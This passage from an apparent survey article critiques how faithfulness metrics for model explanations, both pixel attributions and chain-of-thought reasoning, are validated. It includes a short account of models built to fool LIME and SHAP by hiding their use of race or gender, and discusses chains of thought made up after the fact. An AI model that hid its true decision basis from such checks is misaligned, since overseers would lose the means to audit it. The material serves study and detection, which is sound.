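Authors can gain a similar advantage without optimising anything, by running many metrics and publishing only those on which their method wins. Suppose a new method is no better than its rival and has an independent, even chance of winning on each of ten metrics. If the authors name three metrics in advance, the method wins on all three with probability 0.125. If they run all ten before choosing which to publish, they will have at least three wins to report with probability 0.945.

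The retinal-scan results show how this could work with real scores. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten metrics. Kernel SHAP beats DeepFaith on all three metrics in 20 of them, and DeepFaith beats Kernel SHAP on all three in four. An article that used three metrics could therefore accurately report unanimous support for either method. Readers can check this because Guo and colleagues published all ten scores.

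There is less evidence of how often authors select metrics in this way. Zhou and Shah write that authors usually propose a method, evaluate it on one or more metrics and claim it is superior based on favourable results. They do not count how many results authors leave out, and published articles seldom include enough information to do so. Measuring the effect would require a record of the metrics and settings authors planned to use before they saw any scores.

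## Metrics for language-model explanations

When a language model explains its answer in words, the explanation has no importance values for an evaluator to test. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes natural-language explanations, which give reasons in free text, from chain-of-thought reasoning, the steps a model writes before its answer. The model computes its answer partly from the chain of thought, so an evaluator can check whether altering the chain changes the answer. A post-hoc explanation, which the model writes after answering, cannot have influenced the answer, so it needs other tests.

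### What the evaluator changes

Suppose a model is asked for the total price of three £12 tickets when two of the buyers get £5 off each. It writes "Three tickets cost £36. The discounts come to £10. The total is £26", and answers £26. The table shows how eight metrics would test this explanation.

| What changes | Metric | Procedure | Sign of faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation | Early answering | Cut the chain after "£36" | The answer changes |
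| The explanation | Filler tokens | Replace the chain with dots | The answer changes |
| The explanation | Adding mistakes | Change £36 to £39 and let the model continue | The answer changes |
| The explanation | Paraphrasing | Reword the chain and let the model continue | The answer stays the same |
| The question | Counterfactual edits | Add a random word, such as "rainy" | The answer stays the same, or the explanation mentions the word |
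| The question | CC-SHAP | Estimate how much each word of the question contributes to the answer and to the explanation | The two sets of contributions are similar |
| The model | Unlearning | Train the model to forget the content of one step | The answer changes |
| What a second model sees | Simulatability | Show the explanation to a second model | The second model predicts the answer better than it did without the explanation |

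Tamera Lanham and colleagues proposed the four changes to the explanation in 2023. Paraphrasing is scored in the opposite direction from the other three because an answer that depends on the exact wording depends on something other than the meaning a reader takes from it. Counterfactual edits and simulatability are for post-hoc explanations, while CC-SHAP works for both post-hoc and chain-of-thought explanations. The unlearning metric, from Martin Tutek and colleagues, is the share of reasoning steps whose removal from the model's weights changes the answer. It is slow to compute; Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* that one explanation takes about 25 minutes on Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model.

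Tests using the four changes to the explanation measure how much the answer depends on the text of the chain, which can understate or overstate the chain's faithfulness. A model that can do the ticket sum without a written chain will answer £26 after any truncation, even if the chain correctly describes its internal calculation. An answer may also depend heavily on a chain that leaves out something important, such as a hint in the question that steered the model towards that answer. Some researchers test for such omissions by planting hints and checking whether the chain mentions them.

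### The self-consistency objection

Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank, who introduced CC-SHAP, argue that many of these tests do not measure faithfulness. The tests compare some of a model's outputs with others, so they can show that the outputs are consistent but not how the model produced them. Wang and colleagues take up this distinction and treat self-consistency as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. If they are right, failing several self-consistency metrics is stronger evidence that an explanation is unfaithful than passing them all is evidence that it is faithful.

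One reply is to claim less for the metrics. Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) say in *The Reliance Hypothesis* that altering the chain of thought tests whether the answer depends on it, which is only one aspect of faithfulness. This is a reasonable defence of early answering and adding mistakes, because if the answer changes when the chain is altered, the chain had an effect. It is a weaker defence of simulatability, because a made-up explanation can pass that test if it reveals the answer.

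Wang and colleagues reply by examining the model's internal activity. They run the model twice on each question, once for a direct answer and once after a chain of thought. They then apply a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that breaks this activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Three of their metrics measure how much the features active at the point of answering overlap between the two runs, which is a form of self-consistency. A fourth, the ablation score, measures how much the answer's probability falls when the shared features are removed from the direct-answer run.

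Overlap was generally high but only weakly predicted the ablation score. Explanations with above-median overlap had an above-median ablation score 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the scores were unrelated. This supports Parcalabescu and Frank if the ablation score is the better measure of faithfulness, but that score also has a limitation. Wang and colleagues remove the features from a run that contains no chain of thought. A high score therefore shows that the answer depends on features that are also active after the chain, but not whether the words of the chain describe them. In a case study, some of the important shared features did not appear in the chain's wording.

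### Paris, Berlin and London

A more direct response to the objection is to test the metrics on explanations whose faithfulness is known. Chan and colleagues did this for attributions by using random numbers as the unfaithful explanations, but this doesn't work for text explanations because random words are not coherent. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) instead edit a model's knowledge to create two versions of the model that give the same answer for different reasons.

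Their example is the question "Is Paris the capital of France?" They edit one version of the model to treat Berlin as the capital of France and another to treat London as the capital. Both should answer "No". For the Berlin version, the explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is faithful, and "No, because London is the capital of France" is unfaithful. The evaluator applies the metric to both explanations using the Berlin version, and the metric succeeds if the faithful explanation gets the higher score. The metric's causal diagnosticity is the share of such pairs on which it succeeds.

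In a hypothetical filler-token test, the Berlin version gives "No" a probability of 0.95 after the Berlin explanation, 0.90 after the London explanation, and 0.60 when dots replace either one. The scores are the drops in probability, 0.35 for Berlin and 0.30 for London, so the metric succeeds on this pair. Because both explanations support the same answer and are about equally plausible, a metric that detected only plausibility, or consistency with the answer, should do no better than chance.

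Zaman and Srivastava applied this design to four tasks:

- fact-checking, as in the Paris example
- analogies, such as "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to ___", where the link could be "capital of" or merely "city in"
- object counting, where the model counts the fruits in a list after an edit has turned a grape into furniture and a countertop into a fruit, leaving the total unchanged
- multi-hop questions, which need several facts in sequence

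In the main experiment, the researchers made the edits by stating the new facts in the prompt, and they supplied the explanations themselves. Each cell of the table gives two scores, first for Qwen2.5-7B and then for Gemma-2-9B. A metric that chose at random and never tied would score 0.5.

| Metric | Fact-checking | Analogies | Object counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual edits | 0.000, 0.000 | 0.000, 0.000 | 0.000, 0.000 | 0.000, 0.000 |
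| Simulatability | 0.013, 0.077 | 0.008, 0.007 | 0.011, 0.011 | 0.005, 0.020 |
| CC-SHAP (post-hoc) | 0.554, 0.540 | 0.345, 0.898 | 0.551, 0.466 | 0.475, 0.560 |
| CC-SHAP (chain of thought) | 0.559, 0.598 | 0.318, 0.939 | 0.539, 0.506 | 0.490, 0.540 |
| Early answering | 0.752, 0.416 | 0.501, 0.300 | 0.468, 0.286 | 0.490, 0.465 |
| Filler tokens | 0.824, 0.280 | 0.554, 0.551 | 0.432, 0.266 | 0.515, 0.470 |
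| Adding mistakes | 0.493, 0.405 | 0.580, 0.599 | 0.579, 0.417 | 0.440, 0.550 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561, 0.563 | 0.561, 0.509 | 0.609, 0.581 | 0.510, 0.535 |

All seven metrics often failed to beat chance. Paraphrasing was the most dependable, scoring above 0.5 in all eight cases and significantly so in five, but never above 0.609. No metric was significantly better than chance on the multi-hop questions. That task had only 200 examples, too few to distinguish even a score of 0.56 from chance, so the experiment could have missed a metric that was slightly better than chance.

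Counterfactual edits and simulatability rate explanations coarsely, so their scores near zero probably reflect ties, which count as failures here as they did in Chan and colleagues' test. The Berlin and London explanations both reveal that the answer is "No", so a second model will usually predict "No" from either, and simulatability will rate the two equally. Counterfactual edits probably also produce ties, because neither prewritten explanation is likely to mention a word that the evaluator adds at random.

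Ties also complicate the finding that continuous scores are more diagnostic than yes-or-no ones. On Qwen's fact-checking pairs, the adding-mistakes metric scored 0.074 when it recorded only whether the answer changed and 0.493 when it recorded the change in probability. Breaking ties at random would have produced a similar gain, but it could not explain the filler-tokens metric's rise from 0.008 to 0.824.

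The answer key is reliable only if the edits worked. Zaman and Srivastava checked this with perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text higher probability. They assumed that the faithful explanation should have lower perplexity than the unfaithful one. This held for nearly all the fact-checking pairs but fewer than half of the analogy pairs. CC-SHAP's 0.939 for Gemma on the analogies, the highest score in the table, may therefore reflect agreement with an unreliable key.

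The paper also repeats the experiment with MEMIT, which edits the model's weights. For fact-checking on Qwen, the two sets of metric scores correlated at 0.91, which the paper takes to show that the choice of editing method makes little difference. But the score for filler tokens fell from 0.824 to 0.459, and the score for early answering fell from 0.752 to 0.484. The correlation is high mainly because counterfactual edits and simulatability score almost zero under both methods. Without those two metrics, it is about −0.37. On the analogies, the correlation is still 0.89 when they are excluded.

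### Agreement that is right on one model and wrong on another

Early answering and filler tokens both remove text from the chain of thought. Zaman and Srivastava do not count how often the two metrics are right when they agree, but the metrics' separate fact-checking scores set limits on that rate, as Chan and colleagues' scores did for comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The table ignores ties.

| Model | Early answering right | Filler tokens right | Accuracy when they agree: lowest possible | With independent errors | Highest possible |
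|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.2% | 82.4% | 81% | 93% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 41.6% | 28.0% | 0% | 22% | 32% |

When the two metrics agree, they score the faithful explanation higher at least four times in five on Qwen, but score the unfaithful one higher at least two times in three on Gemma. The task, metrics and editing method are the same for both models. A developer who validated this pair of metrics on Qwen and then relied on their agreement for Gemma would usually choose the unfaithful explanation.

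Zaman and Srivastava suggest that truncated explanations may be out-of-distribution inputs, so the change in probability partly reflects how a model responds to incomplete text. Replacing the reasoning with dots could have the same effect, in which case the two tests would share an artifact that differs between models. Redundancy is another possible cause. The faithful explanation repeats the edited fact, which the prompt already states, so removing the explanation may change little.

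Zaman and Srivastava tested four of the metrics on Qwen models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters and found no consistent improvement with size.

### Labels from expert readers

In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) address the lack of ground truth differently, by having people label real chains of thought. They collected over 1,000 chains from four models on questions about logic, mathematics, biology and common misconceptions. Two experts in language-model reasoning labelled each chain as faithful or unfaithful. The experts looked for signs of reasoning made up to justify an answer already chosen, and for steps with no real connection to the question or the answer.

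The experts first labelled the chains separately, then discussed the ones they disagreed on or were unsure about. Finally, they checked each other's labels and discarded any case they could not settle.

Shen and colleagues measured the resulting agreement with Cohen's kappa, which, like Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The final values ranged from 0.81 to 0.97 across the four subjects. These values are high, but the experts had already discussed their disagreements and removed the hardest cases. Kappa for the separate first-round labels would better measure how clearly a reader can see the signs.

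Even perfect agreement would establish only that the labels are reliable. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe the model's internal reasoning and that they use visible signs as a substitute. The most common sign was a skipped step, at 24%. A skipped step makes an argument incomplete, but the chain is still accurate if the model reached its answer without that step. A smooth and complete chain may also be made up. Wang and colleagues argue more generally that people cannot judge whether a chain matches the internal computation of a model with billions of parameters.

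Shen and colleagues then tested how well various methods detect the chains that the experts labelled unfaithful. Their main measure is F1, which combines the share of flagged chains that the experts labelled unfaithful with the share of unfaithful chains that the method flagged. The table averages the published scores over the 16 combinations of model and subject.

| Method | Average F1 (out of 100) |
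|---|---|
| A language model judges the whole chain | 62.3 |
| A language model judges each step | 54.6 |
| Adding mistakes | 44.9 |
| Early answering | 40.9 |
| Paraphrasing | 39.6 |
| Removing steps | 36.1 |
| Shuffling the answer options | 33.8 |
| Random guesses | 32.2 |

Labelling every chain unfaithful would score about 49 on the whole collection, because the experts labelled roughly a third of the chains unfaithful. All five perturbation methods score below that on average.

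Shen and colleagues conclude that language-model judges are the best detectors. But the judges apply written criteria to the text of the chain, which is also how the experts made the labels. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the judges and the experts share a method, so they may agree partly because they respond to the same visible flaws. The perturbation metrics measure how the model's answer responds to changes, which is information no reader has. They may do badly because they are poor metrics or because they detect something the labels miss, and comparing them with the labels cannot show which.

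The benchmark is still useful for finding chains that look wrong to an expert, which a developer may want to review. But it conflicts with the edited models when used as ground truth for faithfulness. Among adding mistakes, early answering and paraphrasing, paraphrasing has the lowest average when scored against the experts' labels and the highest when scored against the edited models.

### One intervention, three scores

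Two papers from 2026 show how researchers now use agreement among these metrics. Resck and colleagues examined whether models depend more on their chains of thought in languages with less training text. They gave four open models the same 1,347 questions in eight languages, from English to Yoruba, and applied early answering, filler tokens, adding mistakes and paraphrasing. On knowledge questions, changing one word of the chain to its opposite affected the answer's probability for 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba. They propose that models rely on their reasoning when they cannot recall the answer.

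They scored each intervention in three ways. If z is the probability of the original answer before the change to the chain, and z′ is its probability afterwards, the scores are:

- probability drop = z − z′
- log drop = log z − log z′
- flip = 1 if a different answer is now the most probable, and 0 otherwise

For every intervention, each pair of scores had a Pearson correlation of at least 0.67. The probability drop and the log drop ranked the cases almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 1.00. Resck and colleagues argue from these correlations that their conclusions do not depend on the choice of score, and the correlations support that claim.

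The near-identical rankings follow largely from arithmetic. The models were usually almost certain of their original answers (median z was 1.00 to two decimal places). When z is 1, the probability drop is 1 − z′ and the log drop is −log z′. Both rise whenever z′ falls, so they rank the cases in the same order. They would do so even if the intervention had nothing to do with faithfulness, so the correlations don't test whether the interventions measure faithfulness. The flip score, which ignores any fall too small to change the answer, had a rank correlation of only 0.48 with the other two when the evaluators added mistakes.

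Under the log drop, all four interventions showed a stronger trend towards greater reliance in lower-resource languages on knowledge questions than on reasoning questions, and the difference was significant for three of them. This difference makes some rival explanations less likely. For example, if models simply responded oddly to any altered text in Yoruba, the reasoning questions should show the same trend. But early answering showed no significant trend on the knowledge questions, and less reliance in lower-resource languages on the reasoning questions.

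The evaluators' interpretation of paraphrasing also affects how far the interventions agree. Lanham and colleagues counted a changed answer after paraphrasing as a sign of unfaithfulness, but Resck and colleagues count it as a sign of reliance on the chain, and so of faithfulness. They give two reasons:

- Their paraphrases altered the chains heavily and changed the answer in 16% of cases, twice as often as adding mistakes did.
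- Under the original interpretation, paraphrasing and adding mistakes would point in opposite directions on whether lower-resource languages are more faithful.

The amount of rewriting is a good reason to reconsider what the test measures. The conflict with the results of adding mistakes is a weaker reason, because it favors an interpretation for making the interventions agree. Researchers who choose an interpretation partly on that basis cannot also count the agreement as independent support.

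Zaman and Srivastava kept the original interpretation, and paraphrasing was their most dependable metric. Reversing the metric's sign would turn a score of 0.56 into about 0.44 and put it below chance in all eight cases. Resck and colleagues' version therefore needs its own test against known answers. These results don't refute their interpretation, because Zaman and Srivastava's paraphrases may have stayed closer to the original text.

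### Low correlations with earlier metrics

Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that their ablation score correlated only weakly with earlier metrics on one model, Llama-3.1-8B, and one dataset of logic questions. The rank correlations were about 0.10 with the four metrics that change the explanation, 0.25 with unlearning, and 0.30 with CIE, which compares the model's internal circuits with its stated reasoning. They say low correlations are expected because the metrics test different aspects of faithfulness, and they take the results as confirmation that the new score adds information.

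Wang and colleagues take the low correlations between their score and other metrics as evidence that the metrics are complementary. That is possible, but an invalid metric would also produce low correlations. *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness* (Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva, 2026), which they cite in support, suggests a less favourable reason for the disagreement. Wang and colleagues present the comparison as a check for redundancy and do not claim that their score is better than the others. Still, a high correlation could have been taken as validation, so it is hard to say which result would have counted against any of the metrics.

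The correlation of 0.30 may indicate disagreement between the two metrics. A higher CIE score means a larger gap between the internal computation and the stated reasoning, and therefore lower faithfulness, while a higher ablation score means greater faithfulness. Agreement would therefore produce a negative correlation. Unless Wang and colleagues reversed one of the scores, which they do not mention, a correlation of +0.30 means that explanations that score as more faithful on one metric tend to score as less faithful on the other.

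Several features of the comparison could lower the correlations without revealing anything about complementarity:

- Wang and colleagues kept only questions on which the model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought. This leaves out the cases in which the chain changes the answer, where the earlier metrics should detect strong reliance.
- On this model and dataset, removing features that were shared in more than 90% of questions cut the ablation effect to 30% of its original size. The score there seems to reflect generic features more than the content of each question.
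- The published confidence intervals imply that the unlearning result rests on about 100 explanations. A correlation of 0.25 from such a sample has a 95% interval of roughly 0.06 to 0.43.

Measurement noise matters as well. If each metric has a reliability, meaning its correlation with a repeat of itself, the observed correlation is approximately

- observed correlation = true correlation × √( reliability of metric 1 × reliability of metric 2 )

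If both metrics have a reliability of 0.8, an observed correlation of 0.25 corresponds to a true correlation of about 0.31, so the metrics measure largely different things. If both reliabilities are 0.3, the true correlation is about 0.83, and the metrics measure nearly the same thing with a lot of noise. When Wang and colleagues changed the autoencoder's settings on a different model, the ablation scores correlated at above 0.8, which suggests their ablation metric is fairly stable. They would need a similar figure for unlearning to interpret the 0.25.

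Predicting correlations beforehand would help if the predictions ruled out enough results. A prediction of "weak to moderate" correlation would permit almost any result. Researchers who believe that the ablation score and unlearning measure related aspects of faithfulness could instead predict a correlation between 0.3 and 0.7, after correcting for the metrics' reliability. A correlation below that range would count against the claim that the two are related, and one above it would count against the claim that the new metric adds much. To test discriminant validity, the researchers could also predict that the two metrics will correlate more strongly with each other than either does with the length of the chain of thought.

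An even stricter test would be to predict where the metrics should diverge. For example, on questions that a model can answer from memory, filler tokens should have little effect, but the ablation score could remain high if the same internal features support the answer with and without a chain of thought. If the gap between the metrics were no larger on these questions than on others, that would count against the explanation that they measure different aspects of faithfulness. A larger gap would support this explanation, though both metrics could still be poor measures of faithfulness.

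Resck and colleagues tested whether lower confidence explains why models rely more on their reasoning in lower-resource languages. If it did, less confident answers within a single language should also depend more on the reasoning. Confidence and reliance on reasoning were strongly related across languages but almost unrelated within them. Confidence also changed with resource level at nearly the same rate on knowledge and reasoning questions, so it could not explain the difference between the two. The researchers therefore dropped it as a complete explanation.

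## Validating metrics without relying on their agreement

A metric can also be tested on its own, by making a change that should affect its scores in a predictable way. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) presents MetaQuantus, a framework for such tests. Because evaluators can directly check a model's prediction but not an explanation, they disturb the input or the model, use the prediction to tell whether the disturbance was small or large, and observe how the metric's scores change.

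### How MetaQuantus works

The procedure has four steps:

1. Disturb the input or the model so slightly that the predicted label stays the same. For images, this means adding faint noise to the pixels or multiplying the model's weights by random numbers very close to 1.
2. Separately, disturb the input or the model enough to change the predicted label.
3. After each disturbance, produce a new explanation for the class that the model originally predicted, and score it. Repeat this several times.
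4. Compare the scores from before and after the disturbance.

Hedström and colleagues make the comparison with four criteria, each running from 0 to 1, where higher is better:

- stable scores: the p-value of a Wilcoxon test (which checks whether paired scores differ systematically) after a small disturbance
- stable ranks: the share of explanation methods that keep their rank on an image after a small disturbance
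- changed scores: 1 minus the Wilcoxon p-value after a large disturbance
- worse scores: the share of explanations that score worse after a large disturbance

The average of the four is the metric's meta-consistency score. On ImageNet, Hedström and colleagues compared ten metrics, two of which measure faithfulness. Pixel flipping had the highest score of the ten, 0.698, and faithfulness correlation had the lowest, 0.480.

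The table breaks down these two scores, averaged over disturbances of the input and the model. For comparison, the last two columns give the expected results for two useless metrics. One returns random numbers. The other ignores the explanation and returns the model's probability for the class it originally predicted.

| Criterion | Pixel flipping | Faithfulness correlation | Random numbers | Model's probability |
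|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable scores | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0 to 1 |
| Stable ranks | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Changed scores | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.50 | About 1 |
| Worse scores | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.50 | About 1 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.46 | At least about 0.75 |

Faithfulness correlation did barely better than chance. The experiment ranked three explanation methods, so a random ranking would leave a method's rank unchanged a third of the time. The metric samples random subsets of pixels, which probably causes much of the instability. Its ranking for a single image is evidently not informative, though its average over thousands of images could still be.

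The model's probability for the original class, used as a metric, would score higher than any of the ten real metrics. A small disturbance hardly changes it. It also gives every explanation of an image the same score, so the ranks stay the same as long as ties are always broken the same way. A large disturbance changes the predicted label, so the probability of the original class almost always falls. A metric can therefore pass both kinds of test without using the explanation.

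A metric that tracks an artifact can pass in the same way. A network that mistakes black squares for crossword puzzles will probably still do so after a little noise is added, so the misleading scores will be stable. Part of pixel flipping's lead may even come from something other than faithfulness. Its score is the area under the curve of the model's outputs, so it can change with the model's confidence, regardless of what the explanation marks.

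A metric can therefore pass without being valid. Stability under tiny disturbances is close to necessary for validity, at least when judging single explanations, but there is less reason to require worse scores after a large disturbance. The evaluator produces a new explanation after the disturbance, and a good explanation method might describe the disturbed model as faithfully as it described the original. A valid metric would then give the same score and be penalized for it.

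Hedström and colleagues state that reliability does not imply validity, and that nobody can establish a metric's validity without ground truth. They warn that people may misuse the tests or misread the results, which apply only to the experimental setting. Their experiments cover only image classification.

### Removing features and retraining

Another response to correlated errors is to use metrics that fail in different ways. ROAR, ROAD, F-Fidelity and AXE each drop an assumption behind the usual removal metrics but require a new one.

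| Metric | Procedure | Assumption dropped | Assumption added |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR | Remove the top-ranked pixels from all images and train a new model on the result | The original model responds normally to altered images | The new model relies on the same features as the original |
| ROAD | Replace removed pixels with a noisy blend of their neighbours | A fixed colour can stand for missing information | The blend hides the mask and looks normal to the model |
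| F-Fidelity | Fine-tune a copy of the model on randomly masked inputs, then remove a limited number of top-ranked features | The original model responds normally to masked inputs | The fine-tuned copy relies on the same features as the original |
| AXE | Predict the model's output from the top-ranked features, using real data points | Altering a feature is the right way to measure its importance | Features that predict the output are the ones the model uses |

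Hooker and colleagues, who introduced ROAR, acknowledge that the retrained model is not the one the explanations describe. They argue that a fall in accuracy is still good evidence, because the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. If accuracy doesn't fall, the result is harder to interpret. Suppose a loan model uses an applicant's income and ignores a tax record that contains the same information. If the evaluator removes income and retrains, the new model can use the tax record and stay just as accurate, so ROAR gives a bad score to an explanation that correctly identified income as important.

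Hooker and colleagues tested 18 versions of attribution methods on three image datasets, training five networks for each condition. Three gradient-based methods (plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation) did no better than a random ranking of the pixels, though all three had seemed to work when the researchers skipped the retraining. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the attributions from several noisy copies of an image, did far better than random. The researchers noticed that these two appeared to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered across the image.

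That difference in shape may explain part of the result. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) applied ROAR to two useless explanations of bird photographs, one that removes random pixels and one that removes a random rectangle of the same total area. The table shows the accuracy of the retrained networks, where lower counts as better.

| Share of image removed | Random pixels | Random rectangle |
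|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Neither explanation uses the model, so the difference between them cannot reflect faithfulness. This difference is also very large. In Hooker and colleagues' experiments, the three basic gradient methods differed by only 4.2 percentage points on another bird dataset when 90% of the pixels were removed. Real attributions differ less in shape than scattered pixels and a solid rectangle do, but even a small part of this effect could change their ranking.

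Song and colleagues also smoothed real attributions with two fixed filters that used neither the model nor the image. A Gaussian blur improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78. The other filter, which replaces each value with the largest one nearby, improved the ROAR result in 74 and the ROAD result in 76. A theorem called the data processing inequality implies that such a filter cannot add information about the model to an attribution. They conclude that a better ROAR score is not, by itself, evidence that an attribution contains more information about the model.

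Noise reduction cannot explain the success of the random rectangles, because they contain no information about the model. It may explain why blurring an attribution helps, since averaging out noise can make the attribution more accurate without adding information. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already found that smoothing its own attributions brought their ROAR results level with those of two smoother methods.

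### Replacing pixels less visibly

ROAD replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours plus a little noise. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the evaluator solves for all of them together. Rong and colleagues found that, with this replacement, retraining made little difference to the ranking of attribution methods. Rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were removed first, compared with 0.15 and 0.09 when a fixed colour replaced the removed pixels. They therefore skip retraining, cutting computing time by about 99%.

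This result suggests that ROAD has less trouble with out-of-distribution inputs, but most of the evidence for ROAD is itself agreement between versions of a test. The versions use the same masks, so the preference for smooth attributions could affect them all. Rong and colleagues also provide more direct evidence by testing one of ROAD's assumptions, that the blend hides the mask, without using any faithfulness score. They trained a small network to detect which pixels the evaluator had replaced, and it made many more mistakes with the blend than with a fixed colour.

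The blend depends on neighbouring pixels being similar, and *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out that this restricts ROAD to images. ROAD's disagreement with the older pixel metrics in LATEC is a reason to examine ROAD as well as those metrics, since the blurring results show that ROAD has its own bias. Repeating the test doesn't reveal that bias, because a preference for smooth attributions would recur in every run. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* reports standard deviations of at most 0.003 for ROAD results over three random seeds, but this consistency doesn't rule out such a preference.

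### Fine-tuning on random masks

ROAR trains a separate set of models for each explanation method, on masks that the method produced, so the masks can reveal the class. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by fine-tuning one copy of the model on random masks and using it to test every method. The test removes a random selection of the top-ranked features, but never more features than fine-tuning did. For example, if fine-tuning removed up to 10% of an image's 10,000 pixels, the limit is 1,000, so an evaluator who planned to remove half of a 4,000-pixel explanation would have to remove 1,000 pixels instead of 2,000.

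The limit controls how much the evaluator removes, but not the shape of the removed area. Random masks are scattered, while the pixels removed during the test come from wherever the explanation is concentrated. Comparing random pixels with random rectangles would show whether shape affects F-Fidelity as it does ROAR.

To validate F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of random damage to an explanation method, so they knew the correct order of the damaged versions. F-Fidelity recovered this order better than earlier metrics on images, text and time series. An older removal metric sometimes rated completely random explanations above ones that matched the ground truth. Recovering a known order is better evidence than agreement with other metrics, but like the earlier tests with random explanations, it does not show that F-Fidelity can choose correctly between two serious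 methods.

F-Fidelity also shares ROAR's problem of running a different model from the one the explanations describe. Fine-tuning on incomplete inputs may teach the copy to rely on more features than the original did. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) avoids this problem for text by fine-tuning a language model on masked inputs and treating the result as the model to be explained. The fine-tuning did not reduce performance on any of 16 datasets. A developer who deploys the fine-tuned model can test explanations on that same model, but this doesn't help with a model already in use.

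### Testing explanations on real data points

AXE, which Kaivalya Rawal and colleagues introduced in 2025, evaluates explanations without running the model on altered inputs. For each data point, the evaluator takes the n features that the explanation ranks highest and finds the k points in the dataset with the most similar values on those features. The evaluator then uses the model's outputs for these neighbours to predict its output for the original point. AXE's score is the share of correct predictions. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) applies AXE to models that make similar predictions.

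Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on models built to deceive explanation methods. Each model bases its decisions on race or gender when given real data, but uses a harmless feature on the unrealistic inputs that LIME or SHAP generate, so the explanation method names the harmless feature. The researchers wrote explanations that named either the protected attribute or a harmless feature, and scored them in ten cases from credit and criminal-justice data.

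AXE scored the correct explanation higher in all ten cases. PGI, which adds noise to the most important features, failed in three. PGU, which adds noise to the least important features and counts a small change in output as good, failed in seven.

Readers can also use the published results to count how often PGI and PGU were right when they agreed, a figure missing from the earlier diagnosticity studies.

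| | PGU right | PGU wrong |
|---|---|---|
| PGI right | 2 cases | 5 cases |
| PGI wrong | 1 case | 2 cases |

PGI and PGU agreed in four of the ten cases, and they were right in only two of those four. PGI was right in seven of the ten cases overall. Ten related cases are too few to estimate a general rate, and the models were designed to mislead methods that alter inputs.

This result can occur even when metrics don't share errors. Suppose one metric is right 70% of the time and another 30%, and their errors are independent. Both are right with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and both are wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so when they agree, they are right half the time. Combining metrics with different errors therefore helps only if each is better than chance, which is a reason to test metrics individually as well as diversify them.

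The experiment suited AXE because a single feature determined each model's decisions on real data. That feature predicted 96% to 100% of the outputs, while the harmless features predicted 68% to 77%. AXE would have more trouble distinguishing features that are close substitutes. If a model uses income, but postcode predicts income perfectly in the dataset, AXE can give both the same score.

Rawal and colleagues argue that evaluation should favour different explanations for models that work differently inside. AXE can distinguish such models only when their outputs on the dataset differ. If two models have identical outputs on the dataset, any explanation gets the same AXE score for both, even if one model uses income and the other uses postcode. Because AXE doesn't alter inputs, it avoids the strange responses a model can give to altered ones. But altering one feature at a time can help show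 which of two correlated features the model uses, and AXE loses that information.

### A practical protocol

These results and the earlier evidence on shared errors suggest a procedure for a developer who wants to use several metrics. Some steps have published support, while others are inferences.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. List what each metric assumes about the model, the removed features and the shape of the explanation | Inference, using Shanklin and colleagues' breakdown of metrics |
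| 2. Group metrics that alter inputs in the same way | Inference, supported by the similar rankings of pixel metrics in LATEC |
| 3. Count the groups that support a conclusion, not the metrics | Inference from the probability calculations |
| 4. Repeat the tests with several baseline values | Published: Picard and colleagues, and Wickstrøm and colleagues, show that rankings can change |
| 5. Score explanations known to be bad | Published: Hooker and colleagues used random rankings and edge detectors, and Song and colleagues added random rectangles |
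| 6. Write down in advance what result would count against the conclusion | Inference from how easily an evaluator can select favourable settings and metrics |

Suppose a developer believes that a new method explains an image classifier better than Integrated Gradients. The new method wins on deletion, pixel flipping and faithfulness correlation, all with black as the baseline value, and on ROAD and ROAR. The first three metrics form one group because they run the same model on images with pixels replaced by black. ROAD and ROAR are each a separate group, so the five wins come from three groups.

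Even three groups may be too many, because the right grouping depends on which rival explanation the developer wants to rule out. If the developer is worried that the classifier responds oddly to black pixels, ROAD and ROAR are useful further checks. They belong in the same group if the worry is that the new method wins because its attributions are smoother, since blurring improves scores on both. The number of groups helps identify which assumptions the conclusion depends on, but it shouldn't be used in the earlier formulas as the number of independent metrics.

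To test the smoothness explanation, the developer can blur the Integrated Gradients attributions with a fixed filter and score them again. If they now score as well as the new method, its original advantage may have come from smoothness. Song and colleagues also recommend reporting total variation, which measures how much neighbouring values differ, alongside ROAR scores. Across the attribution methods they compared, total variation accounted for 82% to 95% of the variance in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed. This is a correlation, so smoother methods could also be better, but readers need to know the total variation to consider whether smoothness explains a score.

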